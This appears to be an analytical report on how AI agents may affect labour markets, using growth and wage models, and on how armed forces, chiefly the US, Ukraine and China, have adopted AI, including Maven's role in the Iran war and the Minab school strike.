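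GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task, including physical work without robots, given enough computing power. It also leaves out the time technology takes to spread through the economy. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they offer GATE as a guide to the forces at work rather than to exact numbers. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project had announced. Either investors are spending far too little or the model omits something they know about.

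Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to weak links, and the two models support this explanation. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. Using 0.6 in Jones and Tonetti's formula increases the GDP gain from automating all cognitive work from 19% to 84%.

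GATE doesn't calculate wages, so it can't settle the argument about pay. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), covers only two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good.

### Three years or twenty

If AI displaced 32 million American jobs, about a fifth of the total, the losses would average 1.6 million a year over 20 years, or 10.7 million a year over three.

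American employers already lay off more people than that each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in July 2026 and 1.9 million in October 2025, or 20 to 23 million a year at those rates. The slow path would therefore add about 7% to layoffs, and the fast path about 50%.

An increase of half may be harder to manage than it sounds, because most people who lose a job today can look for a similar one elsewhere. A billing clerk can't do that when every billing department is cutting staff. Retirement also helps much less when change is fast. If careers last 40 years, about 800,000 of the 32 million retire each year. Firms could therefore make half of the slow path's cuts without dismissing anybody, but less than a tenth of the fast path's.

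The effect on unemployment depends on how quickly people find new work. In the example from the previous section, 1% of workers lose their jobs each month, 25% of the unemployed find one, and unemployment settles at 3.8%. With about 160 million people in work, the slow path would raise unemployment to 4.2%. The fast path would raise it to 5.9% if 25% of the unemployed still found a job each month, and to 9.4% if only 15% did. This assumes that there are jobs for them somewhere in the economy.

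Losing a job can reduce a person's earnings for many years. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving employees who lost their jobs at struggling firms had lasting earnings losses averaging 25%. In 2011, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that losing a stable job in a mass layoff cost men the equivalent of 1.4 years' pay over the rest of their careers if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%.

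Applied to 32 million people, those figures imply a total loss of 45 million years of pay if displacement is slow, and 90 million if it is fast enough to push unemployment above 8%. The higher figure could be too low, because most of the men in the study could return to an occupation that still existed.

The speed of automation can also determine where wages end up, even when some work always remains for people. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with no limit on how difficult tasks can be, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Faster automation is better for wages up to a rate of about 9% a year. Above 18%, a rate that halves the remaining human work roughly every four years, investment can't keep up, and wages fall to the same low level as under full automation. The thresholds depend on the model's parameters, but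 any economy has some limit on how fast it can build the equipment that makes people's remaining work valuable.

How suddenly automation affects an occupation may depend on how much computing power is available. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, firms automate a job gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, and pay changes smoothly. If it is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as the software works, and pay can drop abruptly when AI becomes able to do the last task in an occupation. Li and Bye estimate that chips made by 2027 could run tens of millions of agents or more, so an abrupt drop is quite plausible for office work, at least in firms that have already integrated agents.

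### Would there be mass unemployment?

Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and longer-lasting. He expects years or decades of disruption as one occupation after another changes, sometimes quickly and often painfully for the people in it.

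His main argument is that people who predict very fast growth together with mass unemployment rarely explain where the demand for the extra output would come from. A carmaker, for example, can't sell ten times as many cars to people who have lost their incomes.

Companies could sell machines to each other instead of selling goods to consumers. In Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenario, 56% of output goes into building more capital under the parameters they chose. An economy could grow very fast by making chips, power stations and robots while few people earn much from it. The argument from demand therefore makes a glut of unsold consumer goods unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will want to hire people.

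Someone eventually has to consume the output, and the models understate how difficult this is. Korinek and Suh's economy has a single representative household that earns all the wages and owns all the machines, so it can live on its capital when wages collapse. A real family with no savings would depend on whatever its government redistributed through taxes and income support.

Economists who expect people to keep working often cite comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising and trading. The principle implies that people will still have something useful to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark gives the example of horses. Britain had more than three million working horses in 1901, and engines then replaced most of them. There was always some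 wage at which a horse would have been worth employing, but that wage no longer covered the horse's feed.

People's pay could fall in the same way. If an agent costs $20 an hour and its price drops by 40% a year, it will cost $1.56 an hour after five years, and people doing identical work couldn't charge more than that. Automation would also make many goods cheaper, so $1.56 might buy more than it does now. But housing needs land, food needs land and energy, and data centres would compete for both. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their model, wages eventually collapse even if there is always some work that machines can't do, and they settle at less than a third of the level they reach without the fixed resource.

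In these models everybody still has a job, because wages fall until employers want to hire them all. In reality, people stop working when a job pays less than the minimum wage, or less than the cost of commuting and childcare. A collapse in wages would therefore cause some unemployment.

A preference for human service could prevent this. People may want a human judge, priest or musician even when a machine does the job well. Korinek and Suh find that wages would keep growing after full automation became possible if there were enough such jobs. But those jobs would have to employ a large part of the workforce, and few people today work in jobs where customers would pay much more for a human.

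Berger's position is strongest while agents can't do physical work and struggle with open-ended tasks, because displaced people can then move into that work, and the main danger is that too many do so at once. It is much weaker if AI can do nearly everything and costs little to run. His evidence that software developers' share of US employment rose over the past year applies only to the first situation.

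Pay in the jobs that agents can't do would be the most useful indicator. If electricians' and nurses' pay rises and former office workers find jobs at similar wages within a few months, that would support Berger and the economists who stress weak links. If pay falls even in the jobs agents can't do while economic growth accelerates, the models of wage collapse would be more plausible, especially if returns on capital are rising and more of GDP is going into chips and power stations. It would also be useful to see whether employers hire people for new occupations or give the work to agents from the start.

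A falling labour share would fit both views, since the share can fall while wages rise. A jump in unemployment during a recession would also fit both, unless people in highly exposed jobs still couldn't find work after the economy recovered.

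## How far have armed forces adopted AI agents?

Armed forces have adopted AI widely, but there is little public evidence that they rely on AI agents for long tasks. More than a million US defence staff have used chatbots, American commanders used AI-supported software to plan thousands of strikes on Iran, and some Ukrainian drones steer themselves through the last few hundred metres of an attack, but none of these uses requires a long-horizon agent.

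### Four military uses

Military office work is much like civilian office work. Intelligence and planning staff use AI to search messages and images or to compare possible operations. Targeting support software proposes places to strike, and a person approves them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks without that approval.

Agents suit office work, intelligence and planning best, because these involve long chains of steps on a computer. Drones usually need much simpler software. In a typical attack with a small drone, the pilot picks a target on a screen, and software then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This takes seconds, and a small vision program on a cheap chip can do it. A country could therefore field a million such drones without having any agents that can plan a supply convoy.

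The line between targeting support and autonomous weapons is less clear. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, regardless of what delivers the explosive.

The table gives the furthest stage, from announcement to proven benefit, for which there is good public evidence.

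| System | Main use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform | Office work | In use; benefits unproven |
| Agent Network, US agents that search intelligence | Planning and targeting support | Announced, with contractors involved |
| Maven, US targeting software | Targeting support | In use in war; faster, but accuracy undisclosed |
| US Autonomous Warfare Command | Mainly drones | Announced |
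| Language models in the Chinese forces | Intelligence and planning | Tested, with some purchases |
| Ukrainian drone guidance | Partly autonomous weapons | In use; users report more hits |

### GenAI.mil

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). The strategy set up seven projects, each with a single leader and a tight schedule. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, lists GenAI.mil, Enterprise Agents and Agent Network among the projects. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI.

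The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, first with Google's Gemini models. By April 2026 it had more than 1.2 million users, who had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people in the department were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December. That is about 43% of the department's 3.5 million staff (Rogelberg 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*).

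Like the surveys of firms, these figures are weak evidence of how much people use the tools. There is one agent for every 12 users, or 100,000 in all, but Jacob Glassman, the official who announced them, did not say how often anyone ran them or what they did. Some could be little more than saved instructions for formatting a memo, made by people trying out a new feature.

The evidence of benefits is mostly anecdotal. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 140 full-time employees, which is tiny for an organisation of 3.5 million people. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring the gains from replacing typewriters with word processors.

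### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, the military project closest to the kind of agent that firms are starting to use. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the Pentagon's AI office leads the project, with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence feeds and military networks and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The main contractors include Palantir, which also makes Maven, and a smaller company, Lumbra.

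The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if that is true, the agents can still have a great deal of influence. If they find 500 possible targets and show a commander only three, perhaps nobody looks at the other 497.

Running continuously is also different from doing a long task. An agent needs a long time horizon to spend two days working out how an enemy supplies its front line, but not to repeat the same ten-second check all day. The Pentagon has published no results showing which of these is closer to what Agent Network does.

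Defense One cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that language models must fail at sufficiently complex tasks because they can do only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. This limits a model that answers in one go, but it matters much less for an agent, which can use more tokens or hand the calculation to ordinary software. A defence intelligence official raised a more practical worry, that governing all the agents people are now building will be nearly impossible.

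Even an AI system that isn't an agent can be dangerous when it gives a single wrong answer. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a US special operations analyst whose chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship.

### Maven in the Iran war

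The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, combines satellite images, radar, informants' reports and other data on one screen. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and Maven can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system. Work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes.

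The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, or one every 86 seconds on the first day and about 400 a day afterwards. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets.

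The count of strikes doesn't measure how much AI contributed. American analysts had been compiling lists of fixed targets in Iran for decades, and the number of aircraft and missiles limits any campaign. Maven clearly sped up the planning, but nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same forces would have struck without it.

Maven's accuracy is even less clear. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather. Those figures are old, and they are most relevant to finding vehicles and other moving targets, and much less so to a building that has been on a target list for years.

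Reports conflict on Claude's role in choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who said Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Both could be partly right if Claude summarised the evidence and other parts of Maven produced the list. Neither account describes an agent working alone on a long task.

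Fast targeting did not win the war either. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from just over 150 to more than 170.

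The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, and American databases still listed the whole compound as military. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently divided the two. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes, but in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

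Torpey summarises the fullest account of what went wrong, which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave to Bloomberg. They said staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to warn them about outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The pace of the opening attack left less time for checks. Across the department, teams that work to prevent civilian harm had also lost about 90% of their staff, and the team at the command running the war had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the launch.

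Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed analysts for missing the changes in the images and the public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school.

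These explanations are compatible. The false record came from human analysts and would have existed without Maven. But software that helps a force strike listed targets faster, without adding checks, also helps it strike wrongly listed sites faster. Suppose one in 1,000 sites on a target list is civilian. A force that strikes 100 of these sites has about a 10% chance of hitting a civilian one, while a force that strikes 13,000 would hit 13 on average, even if its individual decisions were no worse.

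Checking the targets would not have taken much staff time. If a specialist needed 20 minutes to compare each site with recent images and public maps, 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, which is one eight-hour shift for about 42 people or two months for the one remaining specialist. An agent could do much of this checking, and Palantir has since added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the features says they have caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many errors they miss.

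The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, although officials told Bloomberg that its report had been nearly complete for months. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reported that senior officials planned to delay its release until after the midterm elections.

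As a result, outsiders don't know who approved the strike, how long that person looked at the evidence or what Maven displayed. They also don't know whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which Albergotti describes as common practice when a reviewer notices something odd. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. If he is right, the most important unanswered question is whether that person had enough time and information to reject the strike.

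### The Autonomous Warfare Command

*Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. The army, navy and other services would each set up a branch of it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

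An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no such law.

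The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and similar systems for 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute. People can fly many of these drones by remote control, so even if the command meets its deadline, that will be better evidence of how fast drones are spreading than of how fast AI agents are.

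### China

Most of the public evidence on China comes from purchasing records, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes little about what its units use. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. About a third of the contracts were for autonomous vehicles.

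Another CSET report, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covers 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Many of the main suppliers were not traditional defence companies. This suggests that the PLA was buying many separate tools rather than a single system like Maven, though secret contracts could change that conclusion.

The PLA has also tested language models. In a 2024 paper, researchers from its Academy of Military Science and other institutions described ChatBIT, a model for military questions that they built on Meta's Llama, which anyone could download. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned the Chinese model DeepSeek. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners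 48 hours. These times don't show whether the assessments were any good.

None of this establishes that Chinese units rely on agents in their operations. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles, but it didn't show how autonomously they can operate. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no recent combat record by which to judge its AI. For a 2024 CSET report, Sam Bresnick read 64 Chinese journal articles in which defence experts worried about their own forces' data, sensors and testing. Most of this evidence predates agents that can work for a day or more, so the PLA may have moved considerably further since.

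### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has much better evidence of use in combat. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes small AI models that run on cheap chips inside drones. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, a hit takes nearly seven drones on average, and at 75% it takes one or two. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, but the improvement is large and has an obvious cause, which is that these drones can keep going when jamming cuts off the pilot.

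Automatic guidance was still rare in 2024. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it made. Purchases then grew quickly. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

Finding a target is harder than following one that a pilot has already chosen. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Bondar's 70–80% is for reaching the target, so the two figures don't conflict.

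Ukraine also uses AI for intelligence on a large scale. Its forces share a digital battlefield map called Delta. The defence ministry says that Avengers, a vision program connected to Delta, spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The ministry hasn't said how many of these are false alarms or repeat sightings. Like drone guidance, Avengers recognises objects in video but doesn't plan or carry out long tasks.

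Russia has fielded similar technology. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses a small Nvidia computer to search for and select targets. If that description is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon and not just a drone with automatic steering. The agency could examine wreckage, which is good evidence of the drone's parts but can't show how often it chose the right target.

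### Israel and NATO

Israel used AI to propose targets on a large scale before the United States did so in Iran. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong and that reviewers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

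In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven for its operational headquarters. It acquired the system six months after setting out the requirement, and called the purchase one of the fastest in its history. NATO has not published evidence of how much its staff use the software or whether their decisions have improved.

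## What speeds up or slows down military adoption?

How fast a new military technology spreads depends only partly on its price. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argued that a state also needs an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. This idea, known as adoption-capacity theory, explains why even a cheap innovation can spread slowly. For example, suicide bombing costs very little, but the theory predicts that rigid organisations will struggle to adopt it.

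An organisation's capacity for change is harder to measure than its budget. Horowitz used the age of armed groups as a sign of how rigid they were, and critics replied that size would be a better sign. Horowitz's theory is therefore more useful for explaining differences between armed forces than for predicting when they will adopt a technology.

An office assistant is easy to adopt because it costs little and people can use it without changing their jobs. A planning agent is also cheap by military standards, but a headquarters has to decide which records the agent may read, who checks its plans, and what the officers who used to write those plans will do instead.

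A fleet of autonomous drones can be hard both to pay for and to operate. A million drones at $1,000 each, the upper end of the price range for most expendable drones in Ukraine, would cost $1 billion, or about 0.1% of US defence spending in 2026. At $100,000 each, roughly the price of the American Switchblade, they would cost $100 billion, or about 10% of that spending. The force would also need operators, batteries, radio frequencies and rules for sharing airspace with helicopters and artillery.

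Commercial language models lower the cost of military planning agents more than the cost of drones. Civilian customers pay for most of the models' development, so a state no longer needs a national research programme to get a planning agent. The models do little to make a drone cheaper, because most of its cost is in the hardware. If money matters less in adopting planning agents, differences in how well armed forces can reorganise should matter more.

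### What has slowed American drones

Jake Steckler's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), describes eight bottlenecks: technical problems, industry, culture, bureaucracy, politics, testing, integration and human oversight. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, draws on his own service and on interviews with US officials, companies and people with experience in Ukraine. His cases show how each bottleneck slows adoption, but not by how many months.

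The technical and industrial problems are largely specific to drones. A small drone can't carry much computing power, and the best object-detection models that run on one perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. One manufacturer told Steckler that components cost 100 times as much in the United States, which restricts the use of Chinese parts in weapons. A Ukrainian drone maker said it paid its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of American wages. A Ukrainian producer with a British partner beat every American company in the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition.

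Software agents avoid most of this, because they can run in a data centre and be copied for almost nothing. But they still make mistakes and need computing capacity. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but Congress had not approved the money when Steckler wrote.

Military culture can keep bad technology in service, and a force that rewards officers for reporting success could persist with a useless AI agent as easily as with a poor drone. In Iraq in 2006, an American aviation brigade paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The army later tried to repeat this by attaching an ageing drone, the Shadow, to Apache units. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in winds that the Apache could handle. Some units left theirs behind when they deployed, but the army kept the programme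 until 2025. One squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

Bureaucracy held back Replicator, a US programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones. Two officials told Steckler that Replicator had to use the armed services' existing budgets and contracts, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. In November 2025 US Defense Secretary Hegseth issued three memoranda to speed up buying, according to *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025). Steckler notes that central control does not guarantee speed, since the F-35 fighter had a single office and still ran more than a decade late.

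These delays are worse for software in one respect, because a model can be out of date before a two-year purchase ends. The Pentagon has begun to adapt its rules. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance took effect on 8 September.

Politics should slow the adoption of agents less than it slows the retirement of old aircraft and ships, because few towns depend on old planning software for jobs. Congress has repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and members of both parties have protected a troubled class of warship because of the jobs it provides. Resistance to agents is more likely to come from software companies' own employees. Thousands of Google staff protested against Maven in 2018, and Google then let its contract lapse.

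Testing and integration slow the adoption of both hardware and software. The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after the navy ordered it, but testing and development took another six years. Software tests are cheaper and quicker to repeat, but integrating software may be no easier. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler.

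Human oversight matters most when force is involved. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If an agent cut the time needed to find a target from 20 minutes to one, the whole process would take about three-quarters less time with a five-minute wait, but only about a quarter less with an hour's wait.

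### Networks, weak links and an adaptive enemy

Agents face some obstacles that drones don't. A planning agent needs to read intelligence, maintenance records and supply data, which US forces keep on separate networks by level of secrecy. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* quotes Colonel Richard Becker of the army's intelligence command, who said the department didn't have a good grasp of where its data was. He wants a single network and says banks already keep their data together.

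The separation also limits how much an enemy could learn by tricking an agent. The agent could give away anything it can read, so one restricted to supply records would expose less than one with access to everything. A force could split a job among several agents with different permissions, but someone would then have to decide what each agent may tell the others.

Some of the secrecy is unnecessary, and AI might help reduce it. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports on a memo that attributes "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures. But a mistake could be serious, since a wrongly released document can't be made secret again.

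Closed networks also delay access to better models. A software company can give most of its civilian customers a new model overnight, but someone has to install and approve a copy on each classified network. In June President Trump gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that staff could get the most advanced models quickly. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for more secure computing facilities.

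In the field, an agent that relies on a distant data centre stops if jamming cuts its connection. It can resume later if it has saved its notes, but by then the enemy may have moved. A smaller model on a local computer would keep working, though probably with a shorter time horizon. Steckler reports that Ukraine's mix of foreign cloud services, domestic data centres and computers near the front is already under strain.

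Military agents are harder to test than civilian ones because the enemy chooses the conditions. If an agent handles 1,000 randomly chosen test cases without a serious error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 0.3%. That figure is little help against an opponent who looks for a kind of case that fails and then repeats it. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Similarly, an enemy could send false messages to mislead an agent that reads intercepted ones.

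Regular attempts to fool the system would help, but they require expert staff. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and budget by 80%. Trump's June order calls for an AI test range and common testing methods, but the range depends on Congress funding it.

### Redesigning the headquarters

A modern military staff has separate sections for intelligence, operations, supply and so on, a structure that goes back to Napoleon's time. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue in a CSIS report, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, that this structure is too slow and too easy to disrupt. They want smaller staffs in which agents combine intelligence and suggest actions while officers check the suggestions. They compare three staff designs (Networked, Relational and Adaptive) and judge the Adaptive design the most effective and resilient.

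This sort of reorganisation produced the large gains from electric motors in factories, and according to Horowitz's theory it is also the hardest part to copy. The evidence for the new designs comes from research and workshops rather than from war. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, an AI company.

Jensen and Strohmeyer want people to take over if the networks fail, but their proposal would also leave fewer people to do so. If a staff had shrunk from 100 officers to 30, those 30 would have to do the work of 100, perhaps with little practice. Keeping spare officers would be safer, but it would give up part of the saving.

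### The rules on human judgment

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, saying the core was unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It also requires testing, and AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* notes that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

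Steckler says the wording is deliberately loose. It allows for a missile defence system that fires by itself, where waiting for a person could get people killed. But a cautious commander and an impatient one can also interpret it very differently when deciding what is allowed.

The directive covers weapon systems, so it largely doesn't apply to an agent that only recommends targets. A force could fully comply with it and still have a person approve hundreds of an agent's suggestions a day, spending a few seconds on each. The rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict are more important limits on planning agents.

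Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a yearly review after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force. In a letter about the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that enemies could manipulate autonomous weapons into harming friendly troops or civilians. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a proposed law that would keep people in authority over lethal force.

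Strict rules don't always slow adoption. Officers who trust a system's testing are more likely to use it, and the captain who delayed his software update wasn't legally required to.

### What speeds adoption up

War speeds up adoption the most, because it shortens the time between an idea and a result. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." The United States can also move quickly. A small company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later.

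Steckler expects a major war to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles first, while shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would persist. Training also takes time. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, but the first arrived in August 2024 and took several more months to have much effect.

Militaries would learn less from using planning agents in war than they do from using drones. A drone's operator usually knows within minutes whether it reached the target. A commander who follows an agent's plan and loses ten vehicles can't tell whether another plan would have lost five or twenty.

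Fear of a rival's lead also speeds up adoption, and can do so even if the fear is mistaken. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argue that the contest with China will depend on adoption, and that too many of the Pentagon's successful trials never spread. They say Chinese adoption is accelerating, but offer little evidence of what Chinese units use. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Plumb ran the AI office whose demotion they criticise.

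Their best example is a programme to connect American operations centres, which had a basic working version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. They attribute this speed to changing procedures along with the software, and to having operators work directly with engineers. That fits Horowitz's earlier theory better than a simple explanation based on competition.

Orders from the top can remove obstacles that junior officers can't. Hegseth set deadlines for buying drones in July 2025, and the new Autonomous Warfare Command is partly a response to a procurement system that can't keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). But orders work best for things a minister can count, such as accounts opened or drones delivered.

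Buying commercial models saves armed forces years of development, but it also makes them dependent on companies that have other customers and their own views about how people should use their products.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That dependence led to a public dispute in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February. When the Iran war began two days later, Claude was reportedly running inside Maven.

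On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by 2 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic lost in court on 25 September. Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk.

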